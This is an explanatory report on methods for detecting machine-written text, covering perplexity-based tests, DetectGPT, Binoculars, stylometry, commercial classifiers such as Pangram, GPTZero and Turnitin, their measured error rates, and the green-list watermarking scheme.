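Famous texts have very low perplexity because a model's training data contains them many times. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) reports a log perplexity of 1.12 for Bob Dylan's "Blowin' in the Wind", 3.30 for his unreleased "To Fall in Love With You", and 0.67 for the US Constitution. A perplexity test with almost any useful threshold would misclassify the Constitution as machine-written.

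Formulaic prose has the same problem even when it isn't famous. Much of the wording in a contract, a safety notice or the methods section of a lab report follows convention, so a model predicts it easily whoever wrote it. People with a plain style or a small vocabulary can get low scores for a similar reason, which is one reason detectors wrongly flag second-language writers' work as machine-written.

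The third difficulty is that a detector has no access to the prompt. Hans and colleagues call this the capybara problem. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara who is an astrophysicist. The words "capybara" and "astrophysics" are predictable given that request but very surprising from the answer alone, and the answer's log perplexity was 2.20, above the average for human writing. Perplexity therefore does not separate how odd the subject is from how the writer handled it.

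### DetectGPT: comparing a text with altered copies

One way round this is to compare a text only with near-copies of itself, which have the same subject and the same genre. Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, do it as follows:

1. Software blanks out random two-word spans until 15% of the words are gone, and a small language model called T5 fills the gaps. Repeating this gives 100 slightly different copies.
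2. The language model suspected of writing the text calculates the log probability of the original and of every copy.
3. The detector subtracts the copies' average from the original's value, divides by the standard deviation of the copies' values, and flags the text if the result is above a threshold.

A hypothetical machine text might have a log probability of −200, with slightly changed copies that average −215 and have a standard deviation of 6. Its score is 15/6, or 2.5. A human text might have a log probability of −260, with copies that average −261 and the same standard deviation, which gives a score of about 0.2. The human text scores lower because the small changes hardly affected its probability, and its lower starting probability does not matter in itself.

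The reasoning is that a model's own wording lies close to a local peak of its probability function, so most small changes to it lower the probability. A person did not choose words to suit the model, so a small change to a person's text may raise the probability as easily as lower it.

Mitchell and colleagues tested this on five open models, from GPT-2 to the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. Each model wrote passages by continuing the first 30 tokens of human texts. On news, DetectGPT's average AUROC was 0.97, compared with 0.87 for the best earlier method and 0.83 for plain log probability. Its AUROC was lower on Wikipedia paragraphs by GPT-NeoX (0.79) and on three kinds of text by GPT-3 (0.84 to 0.87).

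The method needs about a hundred extra calculations for each text, and it works best with the probabilities of the model that wrote the text. ChatGPT's public interface did not offer these probabilities, and the AUROC fell when Mitchell and colleagues scored texts with a different model. The copies also did not solve the capybara problem. When Hans and colleagues ran DetectGPT on that text, it scored 0.14, just under the threshold of 0.17 for labelling a text machine-written.

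*Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) compares each token with the alternatives a model could have chosen after the same preceding words. This takes much less computation than DetectGPT's method of rewriting the passage.

### Binoculars: dividing by the expected surprise

Hans and colleagues estimate how surprising a text on this subject ought to be, and then check whether the actual words are less surprising than that. They use two closely related models, Falcon-7B and Falcon-7B-Instruct. In the formula below, *A* supplies predictions and *B* measures surprise:

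Binoculars score = log PPL_*B* / log X-PPL_*A,B*.

The numerator is ordinary log perplexity. The denominator, the cross-perplexity, is what the average surprise under *B* would be if *A* had picked every next token.

Suppose that only three words are possible at one point in a text. *A* gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and *B* gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The expected surprise is 0.7 × 0.51 + 0.2 × 1.20 + 0.1 × 2.30, or about 0.83. If the text contains the first word, the actual surprise is 0.51, which is below the expected figure. If it contains the third, the actual surprise is 2.30, nearly three times the expected figure. The detector averages both quantities over the whole text, then divides the actual surprise by the expected surprise. Low scores suggest a machine wrote the text, so the detector flags texts that score below its threshold of 0.901.

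The capybara passage scored 0.73, so its expected surprise must have been about 3.0. The subject was strange, but the wording was less surprising than expected for such a subject, and Binoculars correctly flagged the passage as machine-written.

The division Binoculars uses does not prevent errors on famous texts. It wrongly flagged three of the eleven well-known texts it was tested on: the US Constitution, which scored 0.76, the "I have a dream" speech, and a passage from the television series *Cosmos*. Hans and colleagues point out that a language model is also likely to produce text it has memorised, so flagging such text might be appropriate in a plagiarism checker.

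In its original evaluation, Binoculars detected more than 90% of ChatGPT texts at a false positive rate of 0.01%, without any training on ChatGPT's output. On news articles, perplexity alone detected 65% and Binoculars 95%, even though their AUROCs were 0.99 and 1.00. The news set had only 2,500 human articles, and one false alarm would have given a rate of 0.04%, so the 0.01% figure there means only that the detector flagged none of them.

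The same paper contains an early sign that Binoculars has trouble with newer models. Binoculars caught about 90% of the GPT-4 texts in an existing public collection. When Hans and colleagues gave prompts from that collection to the March 2024 version of GPT-4, Binoculars missed 75 of the 129 resulting texts.

### Stylometry

Stylometry measures writing habits, and scholars used it to settle authorship disputes long before language models existed. One standard method is to count function words such as "the", "of" and "but". *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025) explains that these words are useful because they are frequent enough to measure and because they carry grammar rather than subject matter, so an author uses them at fairly stable rates across topics.

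A detector usually also measures vocabulary, sentence length, punctuation, readability and syntax, such as how deeply clauses are nested. A simple model such as logistic regression then combines these features by multiplying each by a weight, adding up the results and converting the sum into a probability that a machine wrote the text. Because the model has only a few weights, it needs fairly little labelled text, and anyone can see which features produced a verdict.

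Shan and colleagues fed 14 such features to a logistic regression. It classified 91.7% of texts correctly in a test with equal numbers of human and machine texts, covering eight open models and five kinds of English text. The two features that contributed most were lexical diversity (the variety of words in a text) and entropy (how evenly a text uses its different words). Machine texts averaged two standard deviations above human ones on lexical diversity. Accuracy varied with the generating model, from 99% for the small Qwen 2.5 7B to 79% for GPT-OSS 120B. On two newer commercial models, it was 82% (Gemini 3 Flash) and 79% (GPT-5.4-mini).

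Results are better within a single genre. *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026) used rates of grammatical features to distinguish among student reports written before language models arrived, expert writing, and machine text. The model classified 99.5% of the test texts correctly and labeled no student report as machine-written. With only about 170 student reports in the test, the actual false positive rate could still be nearly 2%. Earlier stylometric classifiers ranged from 81% to 98% accuracy, according to *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025).

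Most individual features are less reliable than these totals suggest. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found fewer common grammatical words in scientific texts reworked by a language model than in the human versions. Shan and colleagues found the reverse when three models edited human texts. A rule of thumb such as "AI uses fewer small words" may hold for one model and genre but not for another.

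### Comparing a text with its author's other work

All the methods so far test whether a text resembles human writing in general, but forensic linguists more often test whether it resembles one person's writing. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) distinguishes authorship attribution, which picks the author from a set of candidates, from authorship verification, which decides whether two texts have the same author.

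A test for machine writing and a comparison with a student's earlier work can give different results for the same essay. A student who always writes plainly and predictably may seem like a machine when compared with the general population, yet match their own earlier essays. An essay by a hired human ghostwriter would pass the test for machine writing but fail to match the student's previous work. A mismatch therefore does not show that a machine was involved, since it can also come from a new genre, heavy proofreading or improvement over time.

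*Human-AI Collaboration or Academic Misconduct?* (Oliveira, Mohoni and colleagues, 2025) describes a verification method built from 1,889 documents, with most of the work centred on students at the University of Melbourne. The method turns each document into a list of feature values and uses the differences between the lists. The researchers propose using it to measure AI assistance and discuss it with students, not to punish them.

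Giving a chatbot some of one's old essays and asking it to copy the style has so far worked poorly as a way to evade authorship verification. *PersonalBench* (2026) had language models imitate 50 authors, then used a neural network to score how alike two texts are in authorship. The network distinguished imitations of one author from imitations of another with an AUROC of 0.92, but matched imitations to the real authors' own writing with an AUROC of only 0.63. The models had therefore produced 50 distinct styles, but mostly not those of the authors they were imitating. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) reached a similar conclusion and found that the choice of prompt made little difference, although the strength of the evidence varied with the kind of text.

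### Newer models, short texts and unfamiliar genres

The best recent test of the probability methods uses peer reviews of scientific papers. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, took human reviews from 2017 or earlier and had language models review the same papers. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged none of a separate batch of human reviews. The table shows how many fully machine-written reviews each method caught when the language models were given only the paper and the reviewing guidelines.

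| Method | Caught: GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | Caught: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three open models | Human reviews wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain perplexity | 97.8% | 46.0% | 0.0% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 100% | 72.1% | 0.2% |
| Binoculars | 51.1% | 21.6% | 0.0% |

The detectors rarely labeled a human's review as machine-written, but on the second group of models two of the three missed more than half of the machine reviews. The prompts for that group were also more varied, so the newer models are not the only possible cause of the drop. Binoculars did badly even on the first group, far below its 2024 results, and Saha and colleagues' strict threshold may explain some of that gap. The test did not include DetectGPT. In *Multi-Level Contextual Token Relation Modeling for Machine-Generated Text Detection* (2026), DetectGPT failed almost completely on essays by five older models and did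 somewhat better on answers to a set of questions.

Peer review also offers a rare chance to test the capybara problem, because the detector can be given most of the prompt. Saha and colleagues gave the scoring model the paper's abstract, introduction and conclusion. With this context, plain perplexity caught 59.8% of the reviews by the newer group, up from 46.0%. Binoculars did not improve, as expected if its division already makes up for the missing prompt. The extra context raised Fast-DetectGPT's false positive rate on human reviews from 0.2% to 0.9%.

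Stylometry can also fail on text from models the classifier wasn't trained on. Saha and colleagues trained a classifier on 38 style features, and it caught 99% of the basic machine reviews when its training data included the same models. When they left out one model at a time, it still caught 99% of the reviews by GPT-5 but only 45% of those by Llama 3.1 70B, the older of the two. A university could not have guessed in advance which model would be harder to detect.

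Short texts are hard to classify because a single word can change the measurements a lot. In the five-token example, one unlikely word raised the perplexity from 2.5 to 6.3, but the same substitution in a 500-token text would raise it by less than 1%. Short texts also make style features unreliable. "The" appeared 29 times per 1,000 words in the ChatGPT study of function words. At that rate, a 100-word post would contain about three, and one more or fewer would change the rate by a third.

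Test results mostly support this. Hans and colleagues found that Binoculars caught more machine texts as the texts got longer. Mitchell and colleagues found no consistent effect of length for DetectGPT, partly because T5 did poorly at filling many gaps at once in long passages. Stylometry may need less text than the arithmetic implies. *Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features* (2026) cites work by Przystalski and colleagues in which style features separated human from machine writing even in short samples.

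Probability methods work better than early trained classifiers on unfamiliar genres and languages. Mitchell and colleagues found that detectors trained on English text failed altogether on German news, while DetectGPT did about as well as in English. One threshold also worked across four kinds of text. Binoculars was less reliable in languages that its Falcon models handle badly. In Urdu, Russian, Bulgarian and Arabic, it missed much of the machine text, though it seldom flagged human writing.

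### Asking a language model to judge

A last method that needs no labelled examples is to ask a chatbot who wrote a text. Until recently this worked poorly. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested 72 models released between July 2024 and November 2026 on a sample of 860 documents, giving each model the same instructions. GPT-4o, from 2024, correctly judged who had written a text 55% of the time. GPT-5.2, from 2025, was right 75% of the time, and Claude Fable 5.2 94%. The hardest texts to judge were those that a model had only polished.

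On a larger set of about 36,000 documents, Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts and wrongly flagged one of the 9,687 human-written ones. This matched the performance of Pangram's current trained detector, and one of the researchers works for Pangram. The models also explain their verdicts by quoting the text instead of reporting a perplexity score.

Some of this success could come from models having seen the public test sets during training, so Desai and colleagues also tried 1,000 news articles from after the models' release. The leading models flagged as machine-written between 0.5% and 5% of the articles that Pangram had labelled human. Nobody knows who wrote those articles, so some of the flags may be correct. The researchers also checked whether the models were relying on dates that place a text before ChatGPT. Changing every year to 2026 in 190 documents altered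 at most four verdicts from each of three leading models.

Results depend heavily on the choice of chatbot, and also on the length of the text. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheap open model, misclassified about 14% of the fully human texts in the 860-document sample as machine-written. Desai and colleagues' documents averaged 751 words. *Distinguishing Artificial from Authentic* (2026) found that models' judgments of student work were informative for programming and longer writing but unreliable for short answers. It also found that small changes to the prompt affected these judgments.

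The strongest models can sometimes name a human author without any samples for comparison. Claude Fable 5.2 gave the right username for 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. Their success depends on how much of a person's writing was in the training data. Claude Opus 5.5 could not name the author of any of 91 stories by writers it did not know, so checking an essay by an ordinary student still requires the student's own earlier work.

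## Trained classifiers and their measured error rates

Most detectors that universities and publishers pay for are trained classifiers. Unlike stylometry, which counts features that people chose, they can pick up patterns that nobody thought to measure. Their accuracy depends on which texts their developers trained them on.

### How a developer trains a classifier

Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, trained classifiers for scientific abstracts by a common method:

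1. They took 4,000 abstracts that the journal PNAS published between 2009 and 2018, and had language models rewrite each one. Because every human abstract has a machine version on the same subject, the network cannot succeed by learning which subjects go with which label.
2. They started from RoBERTa, a small language model whose 125 million parameters already encode a good deal about English. The network gives each abstract a score between 0 and 1. Training software compares the scores with the labels and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, then moves on to the next batch.
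3. They held back a fifth of the papers for testing.
4. To set the threshold, they ran the classifier on other human abstracts and chose the score that only 1% of them reached.

They also converted the curly quotation marks and long dashes in every text to plain characters. The journal database had already removed these from the human abstracts, so otherwise the network could have done well just by recognising punctuation.

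A false positive rate of 1% is too high for many uses, and hard-negative mining is one way to lower it. The developer runs the classifier over a large collection of human texts and adds those it wrongly flags to the training set with the label "human". Adding machine texts on the same subjects also helps. The developer then retrains the network and repeats the process. According to Epoch AI, Pangram credits hard-negative mining with pushing its false positive rate toward zero.

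### New models and new genres

A classifier can fail on a model whose writing was not in its training data. Nakajima and Mizuno tested this with 23 models that OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba released between June 2023 and August 2026. Classifiers trained on rewrites by the model they were judging typically caught 99.9% of that model's rewrites. Nakajima and Mizuno then trained classifiers only on the same company's earlier models, which is the situation a classifier's developer faces when a new model comes out. For 18 of the 20 models that had predecessors, these classifiers still caught at least 85% of the rewrites, but they caught only 27% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 4% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model.

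These two models also differed most from their predecessors in vocabulary. Across all pairs of models, a classifier trained on one caught fewer of the other's rewrites the more their word frequencies differed. The time between their releases mattered less. A classifier trained only on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 caught 86% of the rewrites by the much later Qwen3.8, but one trained on GPT-4 caught almost none from GPT-5 onward. Classifiers trained on OpenAI's newest models also missed nearly all of GPT-4's rewrites.

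To detect rewrites by any of 23 models, Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 classifiers, one for each model, and flagged an abstract if any classifier did. This caught nearly all the rewrites but also flagged 12% of the human abstracts, although each classifier alone flagged only 1%. A single classifier trained on all 23 models flagged 0.8% of the human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, even though it had trained on some of them.

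An unfamiliar genre can also cause errors. Four freely available detectors, two of them trained classifiers, had never trained on these abstracts, and each missed more than two-thirds of every model's rewrites. The newness of the models probably contributed to that result, along with the genre.

### The withdrawn OpenAI classifier and the RAID benchmark

OpenAI released a free classifier in January 2023. In the company's own test, it caught 26% of machine texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. OpenAI withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy. According to Pangram's *Yes, AI detection can be accurate*, school administrators concluded that if OpenAI could not detect machine text, probably no one could. The article argues that the technology has improved since. Weber-Wulff and colleagues tested 14 detection tools in 2023 and found them "neither accurate nor reliable", as quoted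 in Indicator's *What I learned running an adversarial test on an AI text detector*.

In 2024, Dugan and colleagues published RAID, a benchmark of more than six million machine-written texts from 11 models in eight genres, with matching human texts. Many of the machine-written texts include changes meant to fool detectors. Most detectors became ineffective when they had to keep false positives low, according to Requarth's summary of the results in *The Problem with AI Detector Companies* (2026).

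RAID's machine texts come from models that are now old, so *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) took only a random sample of 200 human texts from it and generated new machine texts with recent models. Pangram and GPTZero classified all of them correctly.

### Jabarian and Imas's comparison of commercial detectors

Jabarian and Imas tested Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai in 2025. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020: 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a counterpart of about the same length for every passage.

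For each detector and genre, Jabarian and Imas picked the threshold that gave the largest gap between the detection rate and the false positive rate. The table shows the range of error rates across genres and models.

| Length of passage | Error | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long (novels, résumés; 750–1,050 words) | Human flagged | 0% | 0–0.5% | 0.1–0.3% |
| | Machine missed | 0% | 0–3.2% | 0–0.6% |
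| Medium (news, blogs; 200–460 words) | Human flagged | 0–0.1% | 0.5–1.0% | 0–0.3% |
| | Machine missed | 0–1.0% | 0–4.5% | 0–2.1% |
| Short (reviews; 75–135 words) | Human flagged | 0.5–0.8% | 1.0–2.4% | 1.7–2.2% |
| | Machine missed | 0–2.0% | 0.5–7.0% | 0–4.5% |
| Under 50 words | Human flagged | 0–2.5% | 0–3.3% | not tested |
| | Machine missed | 0–22% | 0–44% | not tested |

Originality.ai did not score some of the shortest passages, so Jabarian and Imas left it out of that comparison. The 22% and 44% figures come from very short news items and seem to rest on only nine passages per model. In the other genres, Pangram missed at most 7% of machine passages under 50 words, and GPTZero missed at most 20%.

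The table understates the error rates of all three products, because Jabarian and Imas chose the thresholds on the same passages they used to measure the errors. The effect was largest for Originality.ai, which missed 37% of the passages by Claude Opus 4 with a single threshold of 0.5, but under 5% in any genre when the threshold was fitted to that genre. At 0.5, Pangram flagged no human passages and missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the machine passages, depending on the model. GPTZero missed fewer than Pangram for three of the four models, but it wrongly flagged about 14 of the 1,992 human passages.

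The test also included an open-source classifier that OpenAI had trained on the output of GPT-2, a model from 2019. Its AUROC ranged from 0.40 to 0.78, so on many genres it did no better than guessing.

Jabarian and Imas put every machine passage through StealthGPT, a humanizer, which rewrites machine text to make it harder to detect. Pangram missed at most 5% of the rewritten passages in any genre, and Originality.ai missed at most 21%. GPTZero missed between 26% and 77%. The test covered only the 2025 version of StealthGPT, so other ways of disguising machine text may give different results.

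### Policy caps

An institution that wants to avoid false accusations can base its threshold on a policy cap, Jabarian and Imas's name for the largest false positive rate it will accept, instead of balancing false positives against false negatives. If a university sets the cap at 0.5% and has 1,000 essays that students wrote before ChatGPT, the detector may flag at most five of them, so the university sets the threshold just above the sixth-highest score.

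Applying the same cap to every detector makes them comparable even though their scores mean different things. The table shows the largest share of machine passages each detector missed from any one of the four models.

| Detector | Cap of 0.5% | Cap of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.35% | 0.3% |
| Originality.ai | 23% | 14% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 2.9% |

GPTZero missed 100% of machine texts when its false positive rate was capped at 0.5%. Its false positive rate was 0.7% at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, so about 14 human passages scored as high as most machine texts. Any threshold high enough to exclude those passages also excluded the machine texts. A university could therefore use GPTZero with a cap of 1%, but not with a cap of 0.5%.

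Jabarian and Imas also tried a cap of 0.01% on wrongly flagged human texts, or one in 10,000. Their sample was too small to test this cap, because one wrongly flagged passage out of 1,992 is already 0.05%, the rate that both Pangram and Originality.ai had in this part of the test. TRAILS's *Detecting AI may be impossible. That's a big problem for teachers* reports that Soheil Feizi, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, has proposed the same limit for detectors used on students.

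A threshold that keeps the false positive rate under a cap for Amazon reviews may not do so for lab reports. To rely on a cap, a university would have to set the threshold using older work by its own students and recheck it whenever the vendor updates the product.

The University of Chicago's business school, its Becker Friedman Institute and a Google research programme funded the study. Google makes one of the four language models in the test, but none of the detectors. Jabarian and Imas declare no financial or personal conflicts of interest. Pangram cites the study in its marketing.

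### Epoch AI's test of style imitation

Epoch AI's test used newer models and a harder kind of prompt. Its 495 human passages, each about 500 words, came from 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists and predate 2022. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the machine passages. In the imitation condition, each model saw five passages by one author and wrote a new piece in that author's style. In the basic condition, the same model wrote on the same topic from a plain request such as "Write a short story about a lost dog". Each condition produced 297 passages.

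In June 2026, Epoch AI used the default verdicts of Pangram 3.3.2, GPTZero's May 11, 2026 model, and Originality.ai Turbo 3.0.2.

| Detector | Human passages flagged | Basic prompt: missed | Imitation: missed | Imitation of scientists: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 | 30 of 297 (10%) | 25 of 99 (25%) |
| GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 (1%) | 32 of 297 (11%) | 24 of 99 (24%) |
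| Originality.ai | 19 of 495 (4%) | 1 of 297 (0.3%) | 53 of 297 (18%) | 29 of 99 (29%) |

The basic condition, where the detectors caught almost everything, roughly matches a student pasting an essay question into a chatbot and handing in the answer. Imitation takes little more effort, because the student only has to paste in some earlier essays and ask for the same style.

How often imitations escaped detection depended on the genre and the model. Pangram missed one of 99 imitations of fiction writers but 16 of Gemini's 33 imitations of scientists. GPTZero missed 12 of those 33. Originality.ai had the most trouble with GPT-5.5, missing 13 of its 33 imitations of scientists. These rates are uncertain because each model's group of scientific imitations had only 33 passages, but scientific writing was the hardest genre for all three products. The test did not cover student essays, which could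 be easier or harder to detect than any of the three genres.

In Epoch AI's test, 16 of Originality.ai's 19 false positives were in fiction, where it flagged 10% of the human passages. A year earlier, Jabarian and Imas found that at a threshold of 0.5 it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of human passages but missed many machine ones. The results may differ because Jabarian and Imas took their fiction from novels published before 2000, while Epoch AI used work by recent short-story writers. The company may also have changed the product between the two tests. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) reports results consistent with Epoch AI's. It ranked Pangram first of seven detectors and GPTZero second, and found that Originality.ai caught more machine text partly because it flagged more text of every kind.

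### Tests on admissions essays and scientific abstracts

Admissions essays are closer to student coursework. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) studied applications to an American master's programme in public policy, each with five essays of 250 to 500 words. Essays from 2020 to 2022 predate ChatGPT, apart from a one-day overlap at the last deadline, so nearly every flag on them is a false positive. The table gives the lowest and highest yearly rates.

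| What counts as a flag | Essays wrongly flagged | Applicants with at least one essay wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero: "AI", high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% |
| GPTZero: "AI" or "Mixed", any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% |
| Pangram: "AI" | 0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% |
| Pangram: "AI" or "Mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% |

Neither detector gave a "Mixed" verdict on any human passage in Epoch AI's test, but here such verdicts were common enough to multiply the false positive rate. An admissions office that treated "Mixed" as evidence of AI use would have wrongly suspected about one applicant in 16 in Pangram's best year and one in eight in its worst. The rate per applicant is higher than the rate per essay because each applicant submitted five essays, any of which could be misjudged.

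Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, reached a harsher conclusion from 642 abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Pangram and GPTZero produced no false positives on the 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015. After Google's Gemini 3 Flash rewrote the abstracts to improve the prose, Pangram flagged 64% of the older ones and 80% of the recent ones, and GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. Karr and colleagues call this a risk to honest authors who use AI for editing. But their prompt asked for a rewrite that sounded more human, not for corrected grammar, and many universities would not allow that much help, so whether these flags are errors depends on the rules that apply to the author.

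Pangram missed about 3% of the new abstracts that Gemini wrote from the article alone, and GPTZero missed about 15%. Pangram also flagged 15% of the unaltered abstracts from 2023 to 2025, ranging from 2% in chemistry to 27% in theology. The number of false positives among these is unknown, because the authors may have used AI.

Nakajima and Mizuno ran both Pangram 3.3.2 and their own classifiers on their abstracts. Pangram flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts. To produce the machine versions, language models reduced each abstract to key points and then expanded these into a new one. Pangram labelled 6.5% of GPT-5's versions as fully human-written, but 80% of Muse-Glimmer's. The share it missed also varied by field, from 27% in the social sciences to 45% in the health sciences. This was a harder test than detecting text that a model wrote from scratch, because the ideas in these abstracts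 came from people. Many scientists use AI in a similar way, and conferences and journals already screen submissions with Pangram.

In these tests, Pangram and GPTZero rarely gave older human writing a plain "AI" verdict. Their miss rates varied far more, because the tests used text from different models, with different amounts of human work in it.

### Turnitin's score and the evidence behind it

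Turnitin's detector is part of the plagiarism software that many universities use. Turnitin updated the English version in October 2026. The detector scores each sentence from 0 to 1, taking the surrounding text into account, and labels it as AI if the score is above a threshold. The document's score is the percentage of evaluated sentences with that label. If a paper has 80 sentences of ordinary prose and the detector labels 24 of them as AI, the score is 30%.

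The calculation leaves out headings, lists, tables, references and code, so a score of 30% may not mean that 30% of the whole document was flagged. Papers with fewer than 300 words of prose get no score. If the score is below 20%, the teacher sees only an asterisk.

Turnitin claims a false positive rate of under 1% and says it checks this before each release on more than 700,000 academic papers from before ChatGPT. Because the detector misses some machine text, a paper scored at 50% could contain as much as 65% AI writing. The newest models Turnitin lists as detectable date from March 2026. The detector may also catch newer ones, but Nakajima and Mizuno's results are a reason not to assume so.

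*Turnitin's AI writing detection tool*, from the University of Melbourne, gives figures for an older version of the detector from a white paper that Turnitin released in August 2023. The detector caught 84.2% of AI-written documents in a set of about 7,000. It wrongly flagged 0.7% of 800,000 papers from before 2019, or about 5,600.

For single sentences, the white paper gave a false positive rate of 0.2%, which is the share of human-written sentences that the detector highlights. The 4% that Turnitin published elsewhere is, as Chechitelli defines it, the chance that a highlighted sentence is human-written, which is what a teacher looking at one needs to know. Suppose a set of papers contains 10,000 human sentences, and the detector highlights 20 of them along with 480 machine sentences. The false positive rate is 0.2%, but 4% of the highlighted sentences are human.

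Few outsiders have tested Turnitin, partly because only paying institutions can use it. Luckhurst (2026) reports in *Study finds detectors struggle to accurately identify amount of AI content* that Lucky Atamhenwan tested it on 81 essays, some by people, some by chatbots and some mixed. Turnitin flagged none of the human essays but had trouble with the partly AI-written ones.

*Evaluating the Accuracy and Reliability of AI Content Detectors in Academic Contexts* tested detectors on 192 texts, which included essays by learners of English, professional writing, AI text and hybrids, and used the detectors' scores to classify each text as human, hybrid or AI. According to AcademicJobs, a careers site describing what appears to be the same study, Turnitin was right 61% of the time and Originality.ai 69%, and Originality.ai recognised almost none of the hybrids. Guessing among three categories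 would be right about a third of the time, so these figures are not comparable with accuracy on a two-way choice. In *The Robustness of AI-Classifiers in the Face of AI-Assisted Plagiarism*, Ibrahim, Al Otaibi and Sibai (2025) found that Turnitin did fairly well on plain AI text, slightly worse after paraphrasing and much worse after humanizing.

None of these studies is large enough to confirm a false positive rate under 1%. They do suggest that Turnitin's percentage, which is meant to estimate how much of an essay came from a machine, is inaccurate for essays that mix human and machine writing.

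### Vendors' claims and who runs the tests

Pangram advertises an accuracy of 99.98% and a false positive rate of one in 10,000. Outside tests of its plain "AI" verdict leave the false positive rate in doubt. Its one error on Nakajima and Mizuno's 5,000 human abstracts is compatible with the advertised rate, but it also flagged about 0.3% of applicants who submitted admissions essays before ChatGPT. At one error in 10,000 essays, it would have flagged about 0.05% of applicants with five essays each. The accuracy figure can hold only for texts that are easy to classify. Pangram labelled as human most of the rhyming or repetitive machine texts that Indicator's reporter tested. Those texts were built to exploit a weakness the reporter had already found, and the reporter was still fairly impressed by how well Pangram resisted other attacks.

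In *Originality.ai Outperforms in Peer-Reviewed Study on AI Text Detection in Academic Writing*, Originality.ai tested its own detectors on data from an earlier academic study and reported accuracies of 97.7% and 98.6%. Outside tests have found weaker results, including the false positives Epoch AI found in fiction and a 69% result on 192 academic texts.

Research with ties to vendors is common in this field. Four Pangram employees co-wrote a University of Maryland study that used Pangram to estimate how much American newspaper writing comes from AI. Requarth, who teaches at New York University, criticised the company for profiting from the publicity while its chief executive accused individual journalists online. In April 2026, after speaking to independent computer scientists, Requarth added a correction accepting that Pangram is quite accurate on fully AI-generated text, but still doubted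 that company-reported error rates hold in everyday use. Smaller ties are also common. Isley and colleagues thank GPTZero for free access to its detector, and Karr and colleagues thank Pangram for the use of its software, although their conclusions about it were unfavourable.

A detector's verdict on the same text can also change over time. James Taranto of the Wall Street Journal reran three opinion articles from the Maryland study through Pangram, and all three got a different label from the one in the researchers' database. One changed from "mixed" to fully human. Software updates could explain this, since vendors can change their detectors without notice. Pangram retired version 3.3.2 on September 30, 2026, so Epoch AI's results and those of Nakajima and Mizuno describe a version that the company has replaced.

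## Watermarks placed in the text when it is generated

The detectors described so far look for unintended traces in a language model's text, and those traces differ between models. A watermark is a trace that the model's owner adds deliberately by steering the random draw that picks each token. Testing for it normally requires the owner's secret key.

### The green-list scheme

The best-known design comes from Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. Before each new token, the software does three things:

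1. It feeds the secret key and the preceding token into a hash function, which turns any input into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input.
2. It uses that number to split the model's whole vocabulary at random into a green list, which holds a fixed share γ of all tokens, and a red list, which holds the rest.
3. It adds a constant δ to the model's raw score for every green token, converts the scores into probabilities, and draws a token as usual.

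Setting δ = 2 multiplies the odds of picking a green token rather than a red one by about 7.4. If a model is equally likely to write "big" or "large" and only "large" is green, the probability of "large" rises from 50% to 88%. The lists change with the preceding word, so "big" may be favoured elsewhere. The boost has little effect where the model has little choice. If the model is 99.9% sure that "Obama" follows "Barack", and "Obama" is red, it will still write "Obama" at least 99.3% of the time.

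The detector does not need the language model. It uses the key and each preceding token to work out the green list at every position, then counts how many of the text's tokens are green. A person who writes without the key will hit the green list by luck about γ of the time. Kirchenbauer and colleagues measure the surplus with a z-score. If *G* is the number of green tokens and *T* is the length of the text in tokens, then

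z = (*G* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ)).

The numerator is the number of green tokens minus the number expected by chance, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the green token count in unmarked text.

If a green list holds a quarter of the vocabulary, an unmarked text of 200 tokens would have 50 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of √37.5, or about 6.1. A text with 90 green tokens has 40 more than that average, which gives a z of about 6.5. A text with 70 has 20 more, which gives a z of about 3.3. The table gives the probability that an unmarked text would have at least as many green tokens as each of these. The normal (bell-shaped) curve is the usual approximation, and the binomial distribution gives the exact figure.

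| Green tokens out of 200 | z | Probability, normal curve | Probability, binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 3.3 | 1 in 1,800 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 90 | 6.5 | 1 in 30 billion | 1 in 1.5 billion |

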